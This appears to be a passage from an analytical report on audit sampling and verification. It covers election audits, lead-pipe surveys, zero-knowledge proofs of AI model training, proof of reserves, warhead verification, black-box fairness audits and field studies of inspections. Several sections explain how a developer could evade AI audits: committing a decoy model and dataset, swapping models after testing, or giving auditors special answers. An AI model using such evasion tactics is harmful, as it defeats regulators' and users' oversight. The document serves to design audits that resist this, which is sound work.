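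Colorado calculates its sample sizes from formulas in Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits* (2012). The samples can be small because the audit tests only whether mistakes changed the winner. For a Connecticut contest with a margin of 1% and a risk limit of 5%, an auditor who can compare individual ballots with the machines' records needs to check about 1,200 ballots, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026). Connecticut voters cast about 1.7 million ballots in 2024. The audit would probably miss a handful of misread ballots, but these would be too few to change the result.

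A random audit still depends on the manifest and the paper trail. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) argue that elections should combine a risk-limiting audit with a separate compliance audit, which checks whether the paper trail is intact and accurate enough to rely on. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) call a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence that the paper trail meets that standard.

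Bañuelos and Stark also found an easy way to deal with some errors in the manifest. Suppose the draw selects the 142nd ballot in a container that turns out to hold only 140. The auditor pretends to have found a ballot there, marked in whatever way most weakens the case for the reported winner. They prove this keeps the risk below the stated limit. The method also covers ballots missing from the manifest, if the auditor has a reliable upper limit on how many ballots voters cast. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and there could be as many as 24,000, the auditor draws numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treats any above 22,371 as one of these worst-case ballots.

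This is a rare sample that accounts for items left off the list. It works only because the upper limit comes from outside the list, for instance from voters' signatures at polling stations. If the possible gap is large enough to change the result, Bañuelos and Stark recommend investigating the manifest.

Checking the manifest can take far more work than checking the ballots. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in batch sizes about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the audit, and the usual safeguard is to count every batch by hand. In their model, that count takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the batches to estimate their sizes, checking the voting machines' more precise counts against those estimates, and then counting a random selection of batches by hand. For a statewide contest in California with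 a 3% margin, they estimate that their method would make an audit that compares individual ballots about 438 times faster.

Fuller and colleagues also show how a draw can miss false records altogether. An auditor normally picks one of the machine's records and looks for the matching ballot, but in some systems it is easier to pick a ballot and look for its record. If several ballots carry the same identification number, they can all lead to one genuine record. Someone could then add false records that match no ballot, and the auditor would never come across them. They therefore add a test for repeated numbers.

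### Lead pipes

The American rule on lead pipes lets the audited water systems draw the sample themselves. They have to list the pipes that connect buildings to their mains, identify those that contain lead, and then check a random sample of the pipes they listed as lead-free. According to a 2024 fact sheet from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a system that lists 2,150 pipes as lead-free has to inspect at least 341 of them, and even the largest system has to inspect only 384. If none of the 384 contains lead, that rules out a lead rate above about 0.8%, so a pool of 60,000 pipes could still include more than 450 that contain lead.

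The water system draws the sample itself, with a random number generator or a lottery. Ricou and Epstein object that nobody outside the system can check the draw. A system that finds lead has to report it and correct its inventory, so it has some reason to prefer a clean sample. Even an honest system cannot show that it drew fairly.

Ricou and Epstein propose a remedy that closely resembles NoCherry. Each system would first publish a checksum, or hash, of its list of pipes. Once every system had done so, the EPA or a state agency would publish a random number that neither it nor the systems could control, such as a beacon value. A standard calculation would then use the list and the number to select which pipes to dig up. The system would still do all the digging, but it would not choose the sample. Because each system would file one checksum per cycle with the agency, it could not quietly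 prepare several and keep whichever gave the most favourable sample.

The rule is also lenient about pipes that can't be inspected. If a water system can't get access to a property, it has to pick another pipe at random, so it could avoid a pipe it suspects is lead by reporting that nobody let it in. Ricou and Epstein would fix the order of replacements in advance. This stops the system from choosing the replacement, but the suspect pipe still goes unexamined. Householders refuse access for many reasons, so counting every refusal as lead would be unfair. A better compromise might be to report the lead rate as a range. If householders refused access at 17 of 341 addresses and every other pipe was clean, the lead rate in the original sample would be between 0% and 5%.

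A water system can also influence the pool. The EPA's rule excludes pipes already inspected from the outside at two points, so a system partly controls what the sample will test by choosing which pipes to inspect first. If the pool covers 60% of the pipes listed as lead-free and the sample finds no lead, up to 40% of the whole list could in principle still contain it.

Some pipes have a lead lining, which an inspector looking at the outside can't see. For these pipes, d in the detection formula is close to zero, so inspecting a perfectly random sample of any size will identify almost none of them.

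There are no results yet to judge the scheme by, because most systems have until the end of 2034 to complete the checks. Water utilities have challenged the wider rule, and a federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

### Items outside the commitment

Ricou and Epstein count 6,716 water systems, serving about 4.5 million people, that have filed no inventory at all. The formula that divides federal money for replacing lead pipes treated them all as lead-free. In Texas, the filed inventories cover only 55% of connections. Like the signatures at polling stations, billing records are separate from the list being checked, so Ricou and Epstein would use them to work out how many connections are missing from the filings. They would then audit a random sample of the missing connections too.

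The owner of a private data set may have no record comparable to a bill or a signature for each file, and NoCherry does not supply one. Karamuk and colleagues write that "sampling the committed items shows their quality, not that nothing was left out", and they leave the surrounding audit to establish that the committed items are the right population. If the chatbot company commits to 197,000 clean files and leaves out the 3,000 that contain customer conversations, it will pass, even if the auditor reads every file on the list.

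## Cryptographic proofs and black-box tests: what they take for granted

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every file on a list, so it could support a claim as strict as "none of these files contains a customer conversation" while revealing nothing to the auditor except that the claim is true.

A puzzle about coloured balls shows how someone can prove a claim while keeping the details secret. Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is which. The friend puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he did. If the balls were identical, Ann could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

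*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for proofs about software. The prover rewrites a computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, encodes the steps in a polynomial and commits to it. The verifier then checks the polynomial's values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and a typical system has more than 10^70 points to choose from, so a prover who has altered even one step will almost certainly fail. Many systems generate the random points from a hash, so that anyone can check the finished proof without contacting the prover.

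### What a proof can show about a model

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZKAudit, a system that applies this to AI training. In the chatbot case, the company would first publish a commitment to each of its training files. It would then train the model, publish a commitment to the resulting weights, and prove that the agreed training procedure, run on those files, produced those weights. Later, a regulator could ask for any calculation on the files and weights, such as comparing every file with a conversation that a customer had supplied. The company would publish the result and a proof that it had run the calculation on the same files and weights.

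Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a similar comparison for copyright, checking whether any image in a training set resembled a rights holder's work. The comparison cost $108 for a set of about 1,000 flower photographs. They estimated that proving the training would cost more, at least $282 for a small image classifier whose accuracy was within one percentage point of normal. Verifying a proof took about a hundredth of a second.

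Training proofs have not scaled to large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long and changes the model at every step. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), Tan, Gascón and colleagues estimate that a step-by-step proof of training for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

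Proving how the finished model performs on a test takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a language model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves how well the committed model predicts them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), after a one-off commitment that takes two to three and a half minutes. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. Verification always takes less than half a second. These figures are totals for the main operations, which they timed separately on artificial inputs, not timings of one complete proof for a real model.

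The same method could test whether a model was trained on customers' data. A model that predicts a private conversation unusually well may have memorised it during training. A regulator could choose some conversations and ask the company for a proof of the model's score on each. An unusually good score would be evidence that the company trained on that conversation, but an ordinary score wouldn't rule it out, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

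### A valid proof from the wrong data

None of these proofs shows where the data came from. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns models built from decision trees, a valid proof guarantees that the prover knows a dataset from which the committed model derives. Suppose the chatbot company trains its commercial model on all 200,000 files and a second model on the 197,000 clean ones. If it commits to the second model and uses the clean files as a decoy dataset, the proof will be valid, and a search of the committed files will find no customer conversations.

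Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the training data, and they explicitly exclude attacks in which the developer chooses or forges the dataset. They note that earlier work on training proofs makes the same assumption.

The auditor therefore needs another way to establish where the data came from. Suppliers could digitally sign their files before the company receives them, which would expose an altered copy of a licensed book. Signatures would help less with text the company says it wrote itself, which might paraphrase a customer's conversation.

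Showing that a proof covers all the relevant training also takes outside evidence. A proof about one training run can't rule out another, so the auditor needs to know what else the company's computers were doing. The run may also be only the last stage of training, since developers often adapt an existing model. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes a hash of the starting model along with the data commitment and the final proof. The hash identifies the starting model but does not show its training data, so the proof would not reveal whether the company had used the customer conversations at that earlier stage.

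Finally, the auditor must link the proved model to the one that customers use. Liang and colleagues describe a separate family of proofs, each showing that a committed model produced a particular answer. Their original purpose was to catch services that advertise one model and quietly run a cheaper one. If the chatbot company had to supply such proofs for randomly chosen answers, it could no longer pass the audit with its second model while selling the first. It would also have to pay for each proof.

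### Proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges face the same problem with money. An exchange holds coins for its customers and owes each of them a balance. A proof of reserves is meant to show that it has enough coins to pay everyone.

The exchange first has to commit to the total it owes its customers. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose four customers have balances of 5, 3, 2 and 10 coins. The exchange makes an entry for each customer, containing the balance and a hash of the account details. It then combines the entries in pairs, adding the balances and calculating a new hash from each pair. This gives two new entries, with totals of 8 and 12. Combining those in the same way gives a single entry with a total of 20, called the root, which the exchange publishes.

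The customer with 3 coins can recalculate the root from only the neighbouring entry of 5 and the other pair's entry of 12, then compare it with the published root. If the exchange had recorded the customer's balance as zero, the roots would not match. With a million customers, each would need only about 20 entries. The exchange could still reduce the total by inventing an account with a negative balance, so some newer versions add a zero-knowledge proof that no balance is negative.

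This protects against an omission only if the owner of a missing account checks. If 1% of customers check and the exchange leaves out 100 accounts at random, the chance that at least one of the 100 owners notices is about 63%. But the exchange could instead leave out accounts that nobody has logged in to for years, whose owners are unlikely to check.

The exchange also has to show its assets. It can sign a message with the secret keys to its wallets, and anyone can look up on the public blockchain how many coins those wallets hold. The signature shows that the exchange controls the coins at that moment, but not that it owns them. An exchange that owes its customers 1,000 coins and has 700 could borrow 300 for the day. The borrowed coins would appear in the wallet, but the debt wouldn't appear in the tree, which lists only what the exchange owes its customers. Bank loans, unpaid taxes and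 legal claims would also be missing from the tree. In March 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, warned investors that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and don't show whether the assets are borrowed.

Cankaya's account of how FTX ignored this method and spent its customers' money is broadly right but omits some important facts. Much of the money went to Alameda Research, a trading firm controlled by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, which spent it on investments and loan repayments, among other things. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. FTX was far from the only exchange without a proof of reserves. Kraken completed its first in 2014, five years before FTX opened, but Binance, the largest exchange, published its first Merkle tree only after FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Coinbase relied on ordinary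 audited accounts and stayed solvent. The lack of a proof was therefore weak evidence of fraud at the time. Audited accounts were not a reliable sign of honesty either, since FTX had them too.

An honest proof of reserves would probably have exposed FTX. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, told Bankman-Fried's sentencing court that the exchange had 105 bitcoin left, while its customers were entitled to nearly 100,000. A rush of withdrawals in the final days accounts for some of the gap. But an exchange willing to deceive its customers might also have cheated on the proof, by leaving accounts out of the tree or borrowing coins for the day of the check.

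### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors may need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead without learning its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both.

A bank of detectors behind each object counts the neutrons that pass through. The owner secretly gives every detector a starting count. If a detector would register 300 neutrons behind the reference warhead and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner starts it at about 700. Behind an identical warhead, every detector ends near 1,000, and the inspector sees a uniform image with no outline of the design. The starting counts vary randomly so that even the scatter around 1,000 reveals nothing about the design. If the object differs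 from the reference, some totals will be too high or too low.

The owner could try to pass off a fake by adjusting the detectors' starting counts to suit it. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. Detectors adjusted for the fake would give the wrong totals behind the reference, so each test has about an even chance of exposing the fake, and repeating the test raises that chance. Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations, and a team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated it in a laboratory with arrangements of metal cubes.

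A successful test shows that the object matches the reference. If the reference is a decoy, every identical decoy will pass. One suggested remedy is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector picks, since a country has strong reasons to arm its missiles with real warheads. The inspector then trusts the reference because of where it was found, and no measurement in the protocol could provide that assurance.

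### Auditors who can only ask questions

Many auditors of AI systems get neither commitments nor proofs. They can only send inputs to a model and look at its answers, which researchers call black-box access. An auditor might send loan applications to a lender's model to see whether it approves men and women at the same rate. Even if all the answers are genuine, the lender could change the model the next day.

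In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how an auditor could guard against this. They assume the lender may switch to any other model of a known type that gives the same answers to the audit's questions. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap in approval rates would stay accurate to within a chosen margin for every such replacement.

Random sampling can fail this test. Suppose 800 women apply and the auditor asks about 400 of them, chosen at random. That gives a good estimate of the approval rate for all 800. But if the lender's model is flexible enough, the lender can later change its decisions on the other 400, which could move the overall rate by as much as 50 percentage points.

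An auditor who knows that the model is simple can do better. If the lender approves everyone above some income, ten well-chosen questions can locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the range, so the lender can barely move it without contradicting its answers. Yan and Zhang found a method of choosing questions that no deterministic method can beat in the worst case, but it requires too much computation to be practical. They also designed a more practical version that needs only moderately more questions.

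This advantage disappears for flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any data, no way of choosing questions protects better than random sampling. Such a model's answer about one applicant doesn't limit its answer about another. Before the auditor asks anything, the gap in approval rates between men and women can be anything from −1 to +1, a range of 2. If the auditor asks about a fraction *a* of the men and *b* of the women, the lender can still choose from a range of 2 − (*a* + *b*). Asking about 10% of each group reduces the range only from 2 to 1.8.

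Godinot and colleagues also tested four types of model on three datasets, ranging from 395 to 22,268 people, with audits covering 10% of each. On the largest dataset, simple linear models left little room for manipulation, while the most flexible tree-based models allowed almost the full range of manipulation. Random samples are still useful, because they measure the model as it was on the day of the audit.

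Larger audits reduce this problem, but only gradually. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can always widen the gap after an audit if its model is flexible enough to change any unchecked decision. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 600 of the men and 500 of the women. It could widen the gap by approving the 400 rejected men or rejecting the 500 approved women, which makes 900 possible changes. If the auditor checks 200 of these cases, 700 remain, and the gap can grow from 10 to 80 percentage points. The auditor would have to check all 900 to prevent any increase. In experiments with real models, which are less flexible, companies could widen the gap less than the theory allows, but larger audits still didn't remove the problem.

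### When the auditor gets special answers

A company that can recognise the auditor's questions may be able to cheat during the audit, by answering them differently from ordinary users' questions. Academic studies have repeatedly shown that companies could manipulate fairness audits in such ways. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied whether an auditor could detect this by already knowing some of the correct answers. The auditor collects its own cases with known outcomes, and becomes suspicious if the company's answers are wrong too often.

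The auditor has to keep this knowledge secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both plausible and fair. Even with secret data, their test can't detect a company that changes as few answers as possible to appear fair if the outcomes in that data show no gap between the groups.

In simulated audits using photographs of celebrities and employment data from the US census, companies could hide unfair gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of questions rose from 100 to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases plotted, which was recognising whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so an honest company's model makes few mistakes and extra errors stand out. On harder tasks, an auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a company can hide its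 altered answers among them.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way to do such audits with fewer evaluations by the auditor. Suppose a company claims that its model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the auditor wants to detect an error of one percentage point. This takes roughly 10,000 evaluations, and each may need a human expert. In the simplest version of the paper's approach, the company does all 10,000 and reports every score, and the auditor repeats a small random sample. To shift the average by one point, the company would have to misreport at least 1% of the scores, so about 300 checks would give a 95% chance of finding a false one.

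The auditor still has to collect the 10,000 questions for them to represent real use. Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the company can't substantially reduce this number. If a public program generates the questions instead, the auditor needs to generate only the few it checks, but the result then applies to artificial questions, which may differ from what users ask. The method also can't reliably detect errors smaller than about six percentage points if experts on the two sides honestly disagree about 3% of the answers.

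The method also assumes that the model stays fixed. Couteau and colleagues exclude the case where a company can change its model after learning the questions, and say that any later update needs a new certificate. Having the company commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions would prevent it from changing the model in response to them. To detect a later switch, the auditor would still need evidence that the committed model is the one answering customers.

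## Field evidence on independent auditors, surprise visits and unmonitored days

Random draws and cryptographic proofs help an auditor who wants the truth, but some auditors would rather not find it, because the company they are checking chose and pays them. Economists and health researchers have done field studies on the effects of changing who does the audit, when the auditor arrives or how often measurements are taken.

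### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a certified private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. An audit firm can't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

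Auditors and people at factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 factories, most of them in textiles, into a control group that kept the old system and a treatment group with four changes:

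- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% figure, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

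Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of the control factories, without warning the auditors that they might. For airborne particles, auditors in the control group had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did, apparently because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring a factory properly, even when the factory was clean.

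Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' checks. In the treatment group the gap was about 5 points, or about 80% smaller. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the treatment factories, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that factories in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, from 57% to about 60%, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The estimate also depends heavily on a few extreme readings in the control group. When Duflo and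 colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for those at more than ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor told the truth.

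The trial gives strong evidence for the whole package of changes, but it can't show what random assignment would achieve alone, because every treatment factory got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected the changes to depend on each other. Without the repeat readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose whom to hire, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings.

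There is some evidence that pay for accuracy raised reported pollution. In the treatment group, reported pollution had been falling each season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the pay began. The control group showed no such jump. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed.

The changes also did not persuade more factories to submit audits. In both groups, roughly 30% submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or said the rule didn't cover them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories in the control group deliberately avoided submitting audits.

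Two years may also be too short to see how factories and auditors adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat readings could eventually collude with the auditors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes a possible case of this kind in China's pollution control. Private firms operate air monitoring stations in assigned cities, and the assignments are unrelated to a city's economy or environment. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time that a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. If the firm was returning a favour, the contracts restored the influence that independent assignment was meant to remove.

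### Surprise inspections in Danish hospitals

Factories in both groups of the Gujarat trial knew when their auditor was coming, and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. Hospital inspections raise the same worry. In most countries, the bodies that accredit hospitals set the inspection date 6 to 12 months ahead, and critics say this encourages hospitals to make themselves look better than usual for the visit.

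Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a randomised trial of surprise inspections in Denmark. They invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and was led to expect an inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated each department they visited on 113 indicators covering organisation, patient care and safety.

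The researchers had planned for inspectors to find problems in 5% of ratings at announced inspections and 10% at unannounced ones. Across 16,202 ratings, inspectors found problems in 3.5% and 4.0%, respectively. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points more problems at unannounced inspections to 1.3 points fewer. The difference was similarly small for six standards critical to patient safety, and also consistent with no effect.

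These results make a five-point difference very unlikely, but a smaller effect could still matter. If surprise raised the rate from 3.5% to 6%, which is within the interval, inspectors would find about 70% more problems.

The trial was less precise than its size suggests, because ratings from the same hospital tended to be alike. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity, and is zero if two ratings from one hospital are no more alike than two from different hospitals. Ehlers and colleagues had assumed a value of 0.01, but the actual value was 0.11. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of ratings per hospital and ρ is the correlation. With 704 ratings per hospital, the 16,202 ratings are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, compared with about 2,000 at the assumed correlation.

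Managers who expected an inspection also had no formal incentive to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Some may have chosen not to prepare, since Danish doctors had been complaining about the burden of accreditation, but Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm rumours of this. The hospitals in the surprise group expected an inspection three months later, so a few may already have begun to prepare.

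There may also have been little to find. Denmark monitors its hospitals closely, and both groups met the standards about 96% of the time. The absence of stakes seems the more important explanation, because surprise can only help if announced hospitals use the notice to prepare. But the trial can't show whether hospitals didn't prepare because little was at stake or because they already met the standards.

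Other direct comparisons are scarce. A systematic review, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (2013), found only three relevant articles. Ehlers and colleagues cite an Australian pilot of short-notice inspections, which suggested that more organisations would fail. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a further Australian trial in 2017 led to compulsory short-notice assessments for all the country's hospitals. The Joint Commission, the main American accreditation body, switched to unannounced visits in 2006 on the premise that it was the "right thing to do".

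### Patient deaths during inspections

Surprise prevents a hospital from preparing, but once the inspectors arrive, the staff know that someone is watching. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, looked for signs that this affects patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. They studied 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections.

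Nobody randomised the inspection dates, so Barnett and colleagues had to consider whether the gap was a coincidence. The hospitals didn't know the dates in advance, which made it hard to schedule easier cases for those weeks, and the patients were similar in age, reason for admission and treatment. The comparison used weeks both before and after each inspection, and deaths rose again afterwards, which makes a gradual improvement over time an unlikely explanation. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. The fall on the real dates was larger than 99.5% of the changes on the shuffled ones.

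The effect could still be close to zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points. Major teaching hospitals had a larger fall, from 6.41% to 5.93%, but the estimate for them is less precise. The researchers found no significant change in infections with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, or two standard measures of patient safety. Miller reported in *Under Scrutiny*, for Harvard Medical School, that the researchers suggested staff were more vigilant while inspectors were around. That is plausible, but they did not measure vigilance.

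If they are right, even a surprise inspection shows a hospital performing slightly better than usual. The Danish trial could not have detected this, because it compared what inspectors saw in two sets of hospitals, and staff in both knew the inspectors were there.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

To find out what happens when nobody is inspecting, an auditor needs measurements from those times. Satellites provide them for air pollution in the United States. Counties that exceed federal limits on airborne particles face stricter rules for their factories and can eventually lose federal money for roads. Filter-based monitors are expensive to run, so the EPA lets many sites take a reading only every sixth day, which cuts the annual cost of a site from $41,000 to $21,000. The agency publishes the dates before the year begins.

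*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week and the weather doesn't depend on the agency's schedule. Zou also checked places where the schedule should make no difference.

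| Where Zou looked | Is there a reason to be cleaner on the scheduled days? | Extra pollution on the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Sites monitored every sixth day | Yes | 1.6% |
| Sites monitored every third day | Yes, but with less to gain | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Sites monitored every day | No | None detected |
| Sites for toxic pollutants with no federal limit, mostly monitored every sixth day | No | None detected |
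| 490 sites monitored every sixth day, before they closed | Yes | About 2.1% |
| The same 490 places after the sites closed | No | None detected |

After the sites closed, pollution rose on what had been monitored days and barely changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to the days in between. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual limit, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

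It is less clear who was responsible. When the air is bad, local governments issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitored day. That accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often run well below capacity, so they can easily shift production. But Zou had no direct evidence that any factory did this. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 a.m. and measures the whole column of air, so it can't trace pollution to a particular chimney.

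Zou suggests more frequent monitoring as a remedy, because the gap was much smaller at sites with readings every third day. Even those sites may not be immune, since Zou found a response at the ones far from any daily monitor. A secret random schedule would cost less than daily readings, but someone has to visit the site to collect the filters. If local governments know the dates in advance and help coordinate the cuts, polluters may learn the schedule.

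Continuous monitors avoid the problem of dates, but only while they are switched on. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious gaps in their records, checking whether they tended to shut down when the county issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. It found groups of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator could remove the incentive to switch monitors off by counting a missing reading as a violation, as the NoCherry protocol does with missing files, though this would also punish genuine breakdowns.

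### Methane totals and a lost satellite

Satellites can also check a reported total. Official inventories of methane from oil and gas production are mostly estimates, which multiply the number of wells and other equipment by typical leak rates. The total will be too low if the count misses equipment or if real leak rates are higher than the typical ones. A satellite measurement of all the methane rising from a region includes every source, listed or not, so it can test whether an inventory is complete without a better list.

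MethaneSAT, a satellite owned by the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, took such measurements between May 2024 and June 2025 over 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Emissions were on average 50% higher than official estimates, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases shows that emissions surpass what's officially recorded* (2026). Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, analysed six major basins in more detail and estimated that the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico emitted 408 tonnes of methane an hour (95% confidence interval 303 to 516). Both the American government's inventory and EDGAR, a global emissions database, were consistently too low, even for individual counties and districts.

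Oil & Gas Watch describes this as underreporting by oil and gas operations, but the comparison alone doesn't show that anyone concealed anything. An outdated leak rate would produce the same gap as a deliberate omission. A regulator can learn from the measured total that the inventory has missed a lot of methane, but not which company released it. The gap may come partly from small, scattered sources that other satellites can't see, which MethaneSAT's *First look at a system wide view* describes as often overlooked.

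Inside Climate News reported in *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* that the Environmental Defense Fund lost contact with the $88 million satellite about a year after launch, but had already downloaded the data. MethaneSAT can't show whether a region's emissions have risen or fallen since June 2025. An agreement that relied on this satellite alone would have lost its independent check when contact ended.

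### Organisations that can build decoys

The organisations in these studies mostly used simple methods. Factories paid for lenient reports, and local governments timed their pollution warnings around the monitoring schedule. None of the studies describes anyone building a fake factory or ward. A company or government with more at stake might go further, and not all the remedies that worked in Gujarat would work against it.

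Independent auditors are a remedy for dishonest auditing, but they help less when an honest auditor is given something fake to inspect. In Gujarat, an engineering college's repeat readings could expose an auditor who invented numbers. But if a factory had piped clean water to the place where everyone took samples, the auditor and the college would have agreed and both been wrong.

Surprise is more useful against decoys, if they take time to build or cost a lot to maintain. A factory that turns on its filters only for inspections would struggle with an unannounced visit. A permanent decoy would pass both announced and unannounced inspections, so an auditor who gets the same result from both can't conclude that the organisation is honest. A company can produce digital decoys so quickly that a surprise request for files achieves little unless the company has already committed to the files' contents.

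Continuous measurement forces a cheat to keep up the deception all the time. An operator could pause a forbidden computing job on inspection days, much as a sawmill could stop its machines when a monitor is running, but pausing the job every day would defeat its purpose. The auditor would still have to control the meter, or at least know when someone had switched it off.

The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to a single government hiding a military programme. Zou's 1.6% is an average over hundreds of counties, many of which were in no danger of exceeding the limit, and the gap was more than four times as large in the counties that were. Such a government would have much stronger reasons to cheat than any of those counties.

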